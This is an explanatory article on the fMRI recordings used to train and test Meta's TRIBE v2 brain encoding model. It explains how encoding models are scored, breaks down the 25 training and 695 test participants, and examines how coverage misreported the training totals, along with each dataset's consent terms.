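# The fMRI recordings behind Meta's TRIBE v2 brain model

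## fMRI recordings and models that predict them

TRIBE v2 is an artificial neural network that Meta released on 26 March 2026. It predicts what a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would record from a person's brain in response to a video, a sound or a piece of text. Meta trained and tested it on recordings that other research groups had collected, some from people who spent dozens of hours in a scanner and others from people who spent about one hour.

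### What the scanner records

An fMRI scanner tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen use at only 10–15%. Deoxygenated haemoglobin distorts the magnetic field around it, so when the extra oxygenated blood flushes it out, the signal from that patch grows slightly stronger. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

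The scanner measures it in small cubes of tissue called voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. One voxel can hold about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us*, and a typical recording has about 100,000 voxels. The repetition time, or TR, is the time between one measurement of the whole brain and the next. It was 1.49 seconds in the recordings that d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues used in *TRIBE* (2025), the paper on TRIBE v2's predecessor, so an hour of film gave about 2,400 measurements at each location.

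A shorter repetition time would not speed up the BOLD response, which peaks four to six seconds after the neurons fire and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline. The response to one line of dialogue is therefore still fading while the next few lines arrive. The response is also faint. Koc and colleagues give a typical change of 0.6–0.8% of the baseline signal, and many other things change the signal by as much. Small head movements shift tissue from one voxel to another and disturb the magnetic field. Breathing changes the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the whole brain. The heartbeat and the scanner also add fluctuations.

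Researchers still dispute how faithfully the BOLD signal follows neural activity. TUM's *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator of the brain's energy* (2025) reports an experiment at two German universities in which a stronger fMRI signal went with reduced activity, judged by oxygen consumption, in around 40% of cases. A later reanalysis of the same data found that for 77% of the responding voxels, the oxygen estimates were too variable to show whether consumption rose or fell. Where the BOLD signal rose and the oxygen estimate was reliable, the two almost always agreed. The dispute matters more for interpreting predicted BOLD maps as neural activity than for scoring TRIBE v2, because scoring compares predicted BOLD signals with measured ones.

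### From single syllables to whole films

For a long time researchers coped with slow, noisy recordings by simplifying what people saw and heard. They measured the response to one narrow kind of stimulus and subtracted the response to a control. According to Aliko, Huang and colleagues (2020) in *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli*, language researchers used isolated syllables such as "ba" to locate the processing of speech sounds, and single written words to locate the processing of meaning. Vision researchers used checkerboards and still images in the same way.

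The results often did not carry over to richer settings. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, argue that a model developed under one experimental manipulation often explained little of the brain's response outside it. Researchers therefore increasingly use naturalistic stimuli such as films, stories and podcasts, which engage sight, hearing, language and social understanding together. These stimuli may also save scanner time. *A high-density diffuse optical tomography dataset of naturalistic viewing* suggests that ten minutes of film might replace thirty minutes of separate tasks, but does not present this as a measured result.

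Films make brain responses harder to interpret, because a face, a voice and a swell of music can arrive in the same second and researchers can't tell from the recording alone which of them drove the response. *Rethinking Naturalistic Movie Neuroimaging Through Film Form* still calls controlled designs indispensable for causal inference. Researchers also have to turn a film's images, sounds, words and social events into numbers before they can relate it to brain activity, a step that *Mapping the movie-watching brain with AI-derived semantics* describes as a bottleneck. Pretrained AI models now do much of this conversion.

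### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, set out the standard procedure, which looks like this when a pretrained AI model supplies the features:

1. Volunteers watch a film or hear a story in the scanner, and the researchers record the BOLD signal.
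2. The researchers run the same film or story through an AI model that someone has already trained for another purpose, such as predicting the next word. At each moment they read out the model's internal activations, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. These are the features.
3. A regression finds the weights that best turn the features into the recorded signal.
4. The researchers take a stimulus that played no part in step 3, compute its features and apply the weights. The result is the predicted activity.
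5. They correlate the predicted activity with what the scanner recorded for that stimulus.

Before pretrained models were available for step 2, people often wrote the descriptions themselves. In the dataset that Dupré la Tour and colleagues use for teaching, annotators labelled every two-second block of film by hand with the objects and actions in it. AI activations capture more detail than such labels and need no annotators. Many groups have found that even a simple weighted sum of these activations predicts part of the brain's response to images, speech and text.

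The weights in step 3 have to allow for the delay in the blood response. The usual method copies each feature at several delays and gives every copy its own weight. For one voxel, the predicted signal at time $t$ is

$$\hat{y}(t) = \sum_{k}\sum_{d} w_{k,d}\,x_k(t-d)$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th feature, $d$ is a delay and $w_{k,d}$ is the weight for that feature at that delay. With a repetition time of two seconds and delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, the prediction for second 30 of a film draws on the features at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. A thousand features would then need 5,000 weights per voxel. So many weights can easily fit the noise in a recording, so researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and judge the model only on stimuli it was not fitted to.

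The correlation in step 5 is Pearson's $r$. Suppose a voxel gives these five measurements in a row, and two models try to predict them (all the numbers are invented):

| Scan | Measured | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column has a mean of 2. Subtracting it leaves −1, 1, 2, 0, −2 for the measured signal and 0, 0, 1, 1, −2 for Model A. Multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding up gives 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 = 6. The squares of the measured list add up to 10 and those of Model A's list to 6. Pearson's $r$ divides the first sum by the square root of the product of the other two:

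$$r = \frac{6}{\sqrt{10 \times 6}} \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation for Model B gives 3/10, or 0.30. Model B predicts the right rise and fall but one scan too early, and this error alone removes most of its score. Doubling all of Model A's predictions, or adding 100 to each, would leave its score at 0.77, because correlation depends on the timing and shape of a response and not on its size.

The encoding score, the main measure in both TRIBE papers, is the average of $r$ over all brain locations and all people. Real scores are well below 0.77. TRIBE v1 reached 0.32 on new episodes of *Friends*, a sitcom that made up most of its training material, and 0.21 on six films of other kinds.

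Much of the shortfall is noise that no model could predict. Researchers estimate how much by showing people the same film twice: whatever differs between the two recordings cannot come from the film. If the two recordings correlate at $\rho_{self}$, then the best achievable score, the noise ceiling, is

$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/\rho_{self}}}$$

in the version that d'Ascoli and colleagues used for TRIBE v1. A repeat correlation of 0.2, for instance, puts the ceiling at 0.58. On average TRIBE v1 reached 0.54 of its ceiling, and came close to it in the areas that process sound and language. The paper describes this as capturing 54% of the explainable variance, which is too generous. Variance goes with the square of a correlation, so the share is nearer 30%.

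### One model per person, or one for everyone

Most encoding models describe a single person, partly by choice. Brains differ in their folds and in where particular functions sit, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that averaging a group in a standard template ignores those differences. Fitting each participant separately preserves them and makes every participant an independent replication of the result. Weights fitted to one person also can't be applied directly to another, because voxel 5,000 in one person's scan does not hold the same tissue as voxel 5,000 in another's.

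A model trained on one person has only the hours that person spent in the scanner to learn from, and predicting anyone else's responses requires scanning them and training a new model. Pooling recordings from many people could ease both problems. A shared model could learn what brains have in common, such as how the response to speech unfolds, from everyone's recordings, and use each person's own data only to learn individual differences. For a new person, it could start from the common part. There is some reason to expect that part to be large, since films tend to evoke BOLD responses that rise and fall together across viewers.

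In *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, Irani and colleagues (2024) built a shared model of this kind for still images. All participants share one network, and each voxel has its own short list of learned numbers describing what it responds to. They report that adding other people's data improved the predictions for each individual, and that the model adapted to new people and different scanners with few training examples. The model handled only pictures, though, and predicting responses to a film with dialogue requires one that processes images, sound and language over time.

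### TRIBE v1 and TRIBE v2

TRIBE stands for "trimodal brain encoder". The first version was built for the 2025 contest of the Algonauts Project, a biennial series in which teams compete to predict brain activity. Cichy and colleagues (2025), in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, wanted models that predict well on material unlike their training data. They provided fMRI recordings from four people, which they called the largest set of fMRI responses to films then available. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), whose own team finished fourth, report in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that the training material ran to 65 hours, made up of about 55 hours of *Friends* and four feature films. The organisers held back a further season of *Friends* and six other films, and based the final ranking on those six films. TRIBE v1 came first out of 263 teams with a score of 0.2146, ahead of the runner-up's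 0.2096.

The contest organisers had averaged the voxels into 1,000 larger regions, or parcels, which removes some of the noise along with the fine detail. d'Ascoli and colleagues listed this low spatial resolution among TRIBE v1's limitations, along with its training on only four people.

TRIBE v2 is the same group's attempt to overcome both limits. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes video, audio, and a transcript of the spoken words, or whichever of these a stimulus has, so it accepts a silent clip or a podcast as well as a film. It predicts the BOLD signal once per second at 20,484 points, called vertices, on a standard map of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), and in 8,802 voxels deeper down. The total of 29,286 locations is about 29 times as many as TRIBE v1 predicted.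 Meta's release announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), advertises a 70-fold gain in resolution over "similar models" without naming them. Meta published the code and the trained model under a licence that bars commercial use.

### Deep and wide datasets, and three uses of data

Scanner time is expensive, so a laboratory with limited hours can either record a few people for many hours each, producing a deep dataset, or record many people briefly, producing a wide one. The four Algonauts volunteers provided deep data, contributing about 67 hours each to TRIBE v2's training. In one wide dataset that Meta used, 176 volunteers watched film clips for about an hour each. Deep data are suited to fitting a detailed model, which requires one person's responses to a great variety of material. Wide data are better for finding what people's responses have in common, because averaging many responses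 to the same film cancels much of the noise.

Developers can also use a recording for training, validation or testing. They fit the model's weights to the training data. They don't fit the weights to the validation data, but they use them to make decisions during development, such as when to stop training. Test data should influence neither the weights nor these decisions, so that developers can measure how well the finished model performs on new data.

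d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on deep datasets, with 25 people in all, and kept wide ones, with 695 people, for testing. For validation they held back some of the films, clips and stories in the training datasets, so that no stimulus was used for both training and validation. The model's scores for the 25 training participants come from this validation material. The scores may be slightly too high because the same material was used to decide when to stop training, and they only cover people whose recordings were used in training. The wide datasets are a harder test because both the people and the stimuli are new.

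## How many people and hours the model was trained on

Meta trained TRIBE v2 on 451.6 hours of fMRI recordings from 25 people. Many descriptions of the model give much larger numbers, usually more than 700 people and sometimes more than 1,000 hours, because they include the recordings that Meta kept for testing.

### The counts in the paper

d'Ascoli and colleagues list eight datasets, with the number of people and the hours of fMRI in each. Dividing the hours by the people gives the last column below.

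| Dataset | What people saw or heard | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | A sitcom and four films | Training | 4 | 268.7 | 67.2 |
| BOLD Moments | Three-second video clips | Training | 10 | 61.9 | 6.2 |
| Lebel2023 | Podcast stories | Training | 8 | 85.8 | 10.7 |
| Wen2017 | Silent video clips | Training | 3 | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| All training data | | | 25 | 451.6 | 18.1 |
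| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Full-length films | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | 1.9 |
| Le Petit Prince | A book read aloud | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | 1.6 |
| Narratives | Spoken stories | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | 0.5 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | Film clips | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 |
| All test data | | | 695 | 666.1 | 1.0 |
| Everything | | | 720 | 1,117.7 | 1.6 |

The training participants account for about 3.5% of the people and 40% of the hours. The four from Courtois NeuroMod supplied 59% of the training data.

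D'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model jointly on four "deep" fMRI datasets and tested it on four "broad" ones, according to their methods section.

The 451.6-hour total includes validation data, so the model's weights were fitted to slightly less. For some datasets, Meta held back a random 10% of the films or stories, and for others it used the original researchers' split. If about a tenth was held back from every dataset, about 406 hours remained for fitting.

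After scoring the finished model on the test participants, Meta fine-tuned it in one experiment on up to half of each person's recordings to see how well it could adapt to individuals. The 451.6 hours and the zero-shot results exclude this fine-tuning.

### Where the larger numbers come from

The number of people whose recordings were used for training rose from 4 for the earlier model to 25 for TRIBE v2. Those 25 include the original four, so the new training data amount to 182.9 hours from 21 people. Meta's launch post on X gave "500+ hours" of recordings from "700+ people". In the longer announcement on its website, Meta gives no hours. It says the earlier model was trained on four individuals, then describes the new one as drawing on "a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers". A reader will naturally take both the four and the 700 as training figures and conclude that the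 number of people grew more than 170-fold.

The abstract of d'Ascoli and colleagues' paper, published on the day of the launch, refers to "a unified dataset of over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects". That is accurate for the eight datasets together, but the abstract doesn't mention that most of the people and hours were for testing. According to *Meta FAIR*, a report on the German technology news site heise online, Meta trained the model with more than 700 people and over 1,115 hours of material.

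| Source | People | Hours | Closest match among the paper's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's post on X | 700+ | 500+ | People: all eight datasets. Hours: none |
| Meta's website | More than 700 | Not given | All eight datasets |
| Abstract by d'Ascoli and colleagues | 720 | Over 1,000 | All eight datasets |
| heise online | More than 700 | Over 1,115 | All eight datasets (1,117.7 hours) |

The "500+" hours figure is the hardest to account for. It does not appear in the paper, and the nearest total, 451.6 training hours, is below 500. No combination of whole datasets gives about 500 hours from more than 700 people either. The four test datasets have 695 people in total, so passing 700 requires all four and at least one training dataset. The smallest such combination, which adds BOLD Moments, has 728 hours.

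The "500+" hours figure is unexplained. It is technically true of 1,117.7 hours, but it would be odd to give less than half the total. Someone may have rounded the training hours up and put them next to the number of people in all eight datasets, but this is a guess.

The figure of 1,115 hours is less puzzling, since 1,117.7 is "over 1115". But 1,115 isn't in the paper either, and heise online gives no source for it. The rounded hours in the methods section add up to 1,110, so it can't come from them.

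A later change to the data probably doesn't explain either figure. The current version of the paper dates from 7 May 2026, but the same totals were already public in March. The Daily Pac's *Meta Releases TRIBE v2* (2026), a blog repost of an article from the AI news site MarkTechPost, correctly gave 451.6 hours and 25 people for training, and 1,117.7 hours and 720 people for the whole collection.

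### How test data came to be reported as training data

Other writers reported the combined total as the amount of training data. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* said that the model "was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI data from 720 subjects", and attributed this to the paper. The numbers match the abstract, but they overstate the number of people in the training data about 29-fold and the number of hours about 2.5-fold.

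Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeat the launch post's figures in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, describing the model as trained on "500+ hours of fMRI from 700+ individuals". They ran the released model on 48 YouTube videos and compared the overall strength of its predicted brain response with the moments that viewers replay most. After removing the effect of a moment's position in the video, they found an average correlation of 0.058, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

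The wrong head count doesn't affect that calculation, but it matters for Sahu and Pandey's explanation of the result. They suggest that a model trained on a group averages away the individual variation that a behavioural signal would depend on. The actual group was 25 people, four of whom supplied most of the hours, whereas a group of 700 would be something like a population sample.

*fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a page of documentation for running TRIBE v2 in the Brain Encoding Response Generator, a third-party software package, gives both counts. Its section on training data correctly lists the four deep datasets, with over 450 hours and 25 people. A few paragraphs later, the section on performance describes the same model as "trained on over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects".

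The mistake makes the training set look more impressive and the test results less impressive, because the wide datasets can test the model on new people only if Meta left those people out of training.

### Hours of scanning and hours of material

These totals add up each person's time in the scanner, so film or speech that several people watched or heard is counted once for each of them. The 176 people in the HCP dataset all watched the same hour or so of film, which gives 178.7 hours of fMRI.

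The difference between hours of fMRI and hours of stimulus matters for a model that learns to map a stimulus onto a brain response. Recording the same hour from many people reduces the noise but does not show the model new scenes, voices or sentences, and neither does recording one person watching it repeatedly. The Wen2017 dataset has 3.1 hours of video and 35.2 hours of fMRI from three people, so each person must have watched the video nearly four times on average.

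d'Ascoli and colleagues list hours of video and audio separately from hours of fMRI. For Courtois NeuroMod they give 64.5 hours of video with sound, and for Lebel2023 16.1 hours of audio. The entry for BOLD Moments, 33.2 hours of video, can't be distinct material, because that dataset consists of 1,102 clips of three seconds each:

$$1{,}102 \times 3\ \text{s} = 3{,}306\ \text{s} \approx 55\ \text{minutes}$$

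The 33.2 hours probably include every showing to every participant. That is 3.3 hours for each of the ten people, enough to show every clip 3.6 times on average, which fits the experiment's design because participants saw some clips three times and others ten times.

With BOLD Moments corrected to 0.9 hours, the four training datasets contain about 85 hours of distinct material:

$$64.5 + 0.9 + 16.1 + 3.1 = 84.6$$

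The same sum for the four test datasets gives about 30 hours. So the 1,117.7 hours of scanning cover roughly 114 hours of film, video and speech. The training data include three-quarters of that material but only 40% of the scanning hours.

Adding HCP to the training data would have increased the total scanning time by 40%, from 452 to 630 hours, but the amount of distinct material would have grown only from about 85 hours to 86.

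### Discrepancies within the paper

A few of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent, though this doesn't affect which datasets Meta used for training. The largest inconsistency is in the number of HCP participants, which is 176 in the table and in a figure caption but 167 in the description of the dataset. The higher number is probably right, because the table lists 704 HCP sessions, exactly four for each of 176 people, and the methods section's count of 262 film viewers in the test data also requires 176. Someone may have swapped two digits. If 167 were correct, the overall total would be 711 people instead of 720.

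The hours in the methods section add up to 446 for training and 664 for testing, compared with 451.6 and 666.1 in the table. Dropping the decimals from each dataset's hours accounts for the whole difference in the test data and all but three hours of the difference in the training data. Those three hours come from Courtois NeuroMod, which has 268.7 hours in the table and 265 in the text.

In most of the datasets, a "session" in the table seems to be one uninterrupted recording, and a single visit to the scanner can include several. The 258 sessions in Wen2017, for example, average 8.2 minutes, and the researchers had joined their clips into eight-minute videos. The table lists 1,408 sessions for the four Courtois NeuroMod participants, or 352 each, which would be an extraordinary number of separate visits.

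## The four datasets used for training

To train TRIBE v2, Meta combined fMRI recordings that university researchers in Canada and the United States had collected from 25 participants for their own studies. Each group had chosen its stimuli to suit a different question, so what the participants saw and heard varies a great deal.

| Dataset | Lead institution | What people saw | What people heard | Share of training hours |
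|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Université de Montréal | *Friends* and four films | The soundtrack | 59.5% |
| Lebel2023 | University of Texas at Austin | No pictures | Stories, each told by one speaker | 19.0% |
| BOLD Moments | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Three-second clips | Nothing | 13.7% |
| Wen2017 | Purdue University | Longer streams of video clips | Nothing | 7.8% |

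The 25 participants were healthy adults, 13 women and 12 men, and all the speech they heard was in English. Participants in BOLD Moments watched the clips without sound, though the clips may have had soundtracks. The entry for BOLD Moments therefore contradicts d'Ascoli and colleagues, who describe the clips as "videos with sound but no speech".

### A sitcom and four films

Pierre Bellec, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal, leads the Courtois NeuroMod project, and a donation from the Courtois foundation pays for it. The plan was to scan six people every week for five years, collecting 500 hours of data from each, to train artificial neural networks on individual people's brain activity and behaviour. The participants watched films, played video games, and did memory and language tasks. *Neural Modelling*, a page by the University of Pennsylvania neuroimaging group PennLINC, puts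 the data collected so far at up to 200 hours per person. Meta used about 67 hours per person, all recorded while the participants watched films and television.

Courtois NeuroMod's *Information and Consent Form* (2019) asks participants to make about 73 visits a year, 46 of them for hour-long scans with tasks, for at least five years. Before each scan, staff attached sensors to record the person's pulse, breathing and skin response. They also tested everyone's hearing about once a month, because MRI scanners are loud. Courtois NeuroMod used a Siemens Prisma Fit scanner and held each person's head still with a foam case cut to fit a 3D scan of the head.

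Meta used recordings from three men and one woman, the same four participants whose data the Algonauts organisers released for their 2025 contest. *Datasets*, a page of Courtois NeuroMod's documentation, gives an age range of 31 to 47 for the project's six volunteers when they joined in 2018. Two of Meta's four are native French speakers and two are bilingual native speakers. All four understand English well and watched everything in English, but they do not include the one volunteer whose only native language is English. If people process a second language differently from a first, some of that difference is in the model's largest source of training data.

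The four watched the first six seasons of *Friends*, with each episode cut in half so that they could take breaks. A copying error swapped the first and sixth episodes of the first season, so they met the story slightly out of order. They also watched *The Bourne Supremacy*, *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Hidden Figures* and one disc of the BBC nature documentary *Life*, the last two of them twice. The approximate running times give the total for the films:

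$$100 + 170 + (2 \times 120) + (2 \times 50) = 610\ \text{minutes} \approx 10.2\ \text{hours}$$

Subtracting this from 67.2 hours leaves 57 hours of *Friends* per person, or 228 hours for all four, so about half of TRIBE v2's training data comes from four people watching one sitcom. The second showings of *Hidden Figures* and *Life* took 2.8 hours, which explains why Meta lists 67.2 hours of fMRI per person but only 64.5 hours of video.

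Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, who organised the contest, report almost 80 hours of data per person, including about 12 hours of test material that they held back. The text of the TRIBE v2 paper also mentions over 80 hours, but the 67.2 hours in its table match the recordings the organisers released for training.

Courtois NeuroMod is the only training dataset in which people watched video and heard speech at the same time. It is therefore the only one from which the model could learn how the brain responds to seeing a person's face while hearing their voice. Its soundtracks are also the model's only useful source of music, laughter and other sounds that aren't speech.

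### Stories told by one speaker

LeBel, Wagner and colleagues released the recordings described in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (2023) so that other researchers could study how the brain processes ordinary language. They also published the code for fitting encoding models.

Eight people aged 21 to 34 lay in a 3-tesla Siemens scanner in Austin and, with no other task, listened to stories from *The Moth*, a podcast of unscripted stories that speakers tell about their own lives. Each person heard 26 stories once and a ten-minute story, "Where There's Smoke", in all five listening sessions. The researchers used the repeated story to measure how consistent the responses were. Three of the eight then came back for ten more sessions, in which they heard another 57 stories from *The Moth* and from *Modern Love*, a *New York Times* series.

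The average of 10.7 hours per person therefore hides a large difference. Five people listened for 370 minutes each and three for 999 minutes:

$$(8 \times 370) + (3 \times 629) = 4{,}847\ \text{minutes} \approx 80.8\ \text{hours}$$

LeBel and colleagues round this to 81 hours, while Meta's table lists 85.8. The scanner ran for ten seconds of silence before and after every story. This adds 2.4 hours across the 432 recordings in Meta's table and accounts for about half of the difference.

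The three people with the long recordings supplied about 62% of this dataset, and they had the most repeatable brain responses of the eight participants. Together with the four *Friends* viewers, they supplied about 71% of all TRIBE v2's training hours.

Participants in this dataset heard one person's voice with no scene to look at, whereas dialogue in *Friends* nearly always comes with a face, a gesture or a laugh from the audience. LeBel and colleagues also checked the timing of every word by hand, which helps with a model like TRIBE v2 that requires word timings. The range of speech is narrow, however, because the stories are mostly about personal experiences and contain no conversation.

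### Three-second clips

Lahner, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) used three-second videos in *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset* because they wanted a stimulus between a photograph and a feature film. Three seconds is long enough to show a complete action, such as someone opening a door. A longer clip might also show the person walking into the kitchen and taking off a jacket, and the brain responses to those actions would be hard to tell apart.

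One of the datasets uses 1,102 clips of everyday events from Memento10k, a collection that other researchers had built to study which videos people remember. It excludes clips with on-screen text, excessive camera movement or upsetting content. Putting a clip's frames in random order made a neural network worse at predicting the brain's response in most of the regions examined, which suggests that the recordings reflect how an event unfolds as well as what is in the picture.

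Ten people with an average age of 27 watched the clips over four sessions, for $90 a session. They had to keep their eyes on a red cross in the middle of the screen. Between some of the clips, the screen went blank and the cross darkened for a second, and they pressed a button when they noticed. They were right about 96% of the time, so they were evidently awake and looking at the cross. But people normally move their eyes when they watch videos, and the *Friends* viewers had no such task.

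The design also settles what Meta's 33.2 hours of video are. Each person saw 1,000 clips three times and the other 102 ten times:

$$(1{,}000 \times 3) + (102 \times 10) = 4{,}020\ \text{showings}$$

Each showing lasted three seconds, which gives 3.35 hours per participant and 33.5 hours for all ten. The table's total of 33.2 hours is within 1% of this, so it includes every showing to every participant.

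The 61.9 hours of fMRI can be worked out in the same way, from the number and length of the scanning runs:

| What was on the screen | Hours for all ten people |
|---|---|
| Clips | 33.5 |
| One-second gaps after the clips | 11.2 |
| Four-second blank trials | 14.8 |
| A cross at the start and end of each run | 2.4 |
| Total | 61.9 |

The participants spent 46% of the time looking at a cross on a blank screen. These hours are still useful for training because the BOLD response to a clip peaks after the clip ends.

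Lahner and colleagues meant the 102 clips shown ten times to be used for testing models. d'Ascoli and colleagues kept that split, so they held back 15.6 hours, about a quarter of the BOLD Moments recordings, for validation. If they also held back a tenth of every other dataset, about 397 of the 451.6 training hours were left for fitting the model's weights.

### The missing sound

Lahner and colleagues state that they showed the clips without sound. But Meta's table lists 32.2 hours of audio for BOLD Moments, slightly less than the 33.2 hours of video, presumably because a few clips have no soundtrack. Meta seems to have extracted the sound from the video files and given it to the network as if the participants had heard it.

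If so, the network was trained to match a soundtrack to the brain activity of people who had heard only the scanner. A clip of a barking dog, for example, would be paired with brain activity that included no response to barking. Such examples can't teach a model how the brain responds to sound, and they might teach it that sounds other than speech have little effect.

The error may do limited harm because TRIBE v2 has separate weights for each training participant in its final layer, so it could learn that these ten people did not respond to the soundtracks. But the error could still affect the part of the network that all participants share. Meta could measure the effect by training the model again without the BOLD Moments audio and comparing the two models' predictions for the auditory cortex.

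Two of the four training datasets, with 21.5% of the hours, have pictures alone, and none has sound without speech. Because of the mistake, Meta describes the four as covering speech with pictures, speech alone, sound without speech, and pictures alone.

### Silent video streams

The smallest and oldest dataset comes from Purdue University. In *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision* (2016), Wen, Shi and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs could predict the brain's response to video. Their network, AlexNet, could not represent motion or remember earlier frames, but it still predicted responses across nearly the whole visual cortex. Its predictions were less accurate along the dorsal stream, the pathway from the back of the brain towards the top. The paper appeared in a journal in 2018, and Meta labels the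 data Wen2017.

Three women aged 22 to 25 watched the videos through goggles inside a 3-tesla General Electric scanner. Like the BOLD Moments participants, they had to keep their eyes on a central cross. The picture spanned about 20 degrees of their visual field, four times the width of the BOLD Moments clips, so it covered much more of their peripheral vision. The brain images were coarser than those in BOLD Moments, with cubic voxels measuring 3.5 millimetres per side instead of 2.5, or about 2.7 times the volume.

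The researchers took 972 clips of people, animals and scenes from YouTube and from Videoblocks, a supplier of stock footage. They joined 374 of them into a 2.4-hour film and showed it twice. The other 598 went into a 40-minute film, which they showed ten times:

$$(2 \times 2.4) + \left(10 \times \tfrac{40}{60}\right) \approx 11.5\ \text{hours per person}$$

Participants spent 58% of their viewing time on the same 40 minutes of film, which Wen and colleagues showed ten times. Averaging the ten recordings removed most of the noise and gave them a clean signal for testing their own models. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't specify how they divided this dataset. If they used the 40-minute film for validation, only about 15 of the 35.2 hours were available for training, and the total for all four datasets falls from about 397 hours to about 380.

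Wen2017 has less footage than *Friends* but more varied scenes for its length, and it has no plot or dialogue. The clips in the long film average 23 seconds and, unlike those in BOLD Moments, run straight into one another. The model therefore trains on continuous viewing in which only the picture can explain the response.

### Repeated material

The four groups made very different choices about how often to repeat a stimulus.

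| Participants | Hours of stimulus or scanning per person | Hours of different material per person |
|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod, 4 people | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Lebel2023, 3 people | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Lebel2023, 5 people | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| BOLD Moments, 10 people | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Wen2017, 3 people | 11.5 | 3.1 |

The first row gives total scanning time, and the other rows leave out silences and blank screens. In both silent datasets, participants spent nearly three-quarters of their viewing time on clips they had already seen. All ten BOLD Moments participants saw the same 55 minutes of video.

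The silent datasets account for 21.5% of the hours, but they have only about 4 hours of distinct video between them, against 64.5 hours in Courtois NeuroMod. They are therefore a smaller part of the model's visual training than their share of the hours suggests. They do add variety, since a few minutes of unrelated clips can show more kinds of places and activities than several hours of scenes set in the same two flats and a café.

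### What the participants agreed to

Participants in all four studies gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved each study. The public terms differ in how much they cover.

LeBel and colleagues obtained participants' written consent to take part and to have their data shared publicly. Wen and colleagues report written consent under a protocol that Purdue University's ethics board approved, and Lahner and colleagues report informed consent with approval from MIT's board. Neither of these last two descriptions covers later use by other organisations.

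The Courtois NeuroMod form is the most detailed. Participants keep ownership of their data, and the project may not sell the data or use them for anything except research. The project's director acts as trustee and makes decisions about sharing the data with other researchers. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, but the project keeps the data it has already recorded.

The form also says that the researchers plan to use the brain images to train an artificial system to behave in "a more flexible, human-like manner" and to adapt quickly to new tasks. TRIBE v2 differs from this plan because it predicts brain scans and doesn't perform the tasks itself. Still, the four people who supplied most of its training data knew from the start that researchers wanted to train neural networks on their brain activity.

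Participants also chose separately how widely to share their recordings. Courtois NeuroMod's *Access to Data* names three who chose to release theirs openly through the Canadian Open Neuroscience Portal (CONP). All three are in Meta's training set, along with a fourth person who is not on that list. PennLINC counts four participants who have shared their data without restriction, so the fourth person probably agreed later. CONP's consent guide requires that participants agreed in advance to open sharing, or that their earlier consent covers the same core points.

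### Whether an outsider could rebuild the training set

The story recordings are the easiest to get. LeBel and colleagues put the brain scans, the audio of every story and the timed transcripts on OpenNeuro, a public repository for brain imaging data. Anyone can download both the stimuli and the brain responses that an encoding model needs.

Courtois NeuroMod releases its brain recordings under CC0, a public-domain dedication that allows any use, including commercial use. The limit to research therefore comes from the participants' consent, not the copyright licence. CC0 can't cover *Friends* or *The Wolf of Wall Street*, because the project doesn't own them. The notice on Courtois NeuroMod's *Cneuromod shinobi stimuli dataset*, which contains video game material, excludes copyrighted content from the CC0 terms and allows its use only for scientific research. The same restriction presumably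 applies to the films and the sitcom.

Researchers can nevertheless obtain the episodes and films. The Algonauts organisers gave both to contestants along with the brain recordings. The project's download instructions for approved users with a login include a command for fetching the four films. The project cut each film into segments of about ten minutes, faded each segment to black and repeated a few seconds at the start of the next. DVDs would therefore be a poor substitute, because a model must be given exactly what was on the screen at each moment.

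An outsider rebuilding TRIBE v2 would need the full-resolution recordings from Courtois NeuroMod, because the contest data contain only averages for 1,000 brain regions. Access to the recordings of all six participants requires a description of the planned analyses, a committee's approval, and an agreement signed by a representative of the researcher's academic institution. Meta used recordings from only the four participants in the contest release, and d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the other two people's recordings were not publicly available when they wrote.

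Lahner and colleagues provide the BOLD Moments scans in raw and processed form. The clips have their own licensing restrictions, so the researchers could not print frames from them and illustrated their paper with a YouTube video instead.

*Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* also uses the Purdue recordings, under the name "PURR dataset", presumably after the Purdue University Research Repository. The video clips came from websites whose contents change, so an outsider could not rely on finding them again and would need the original files.

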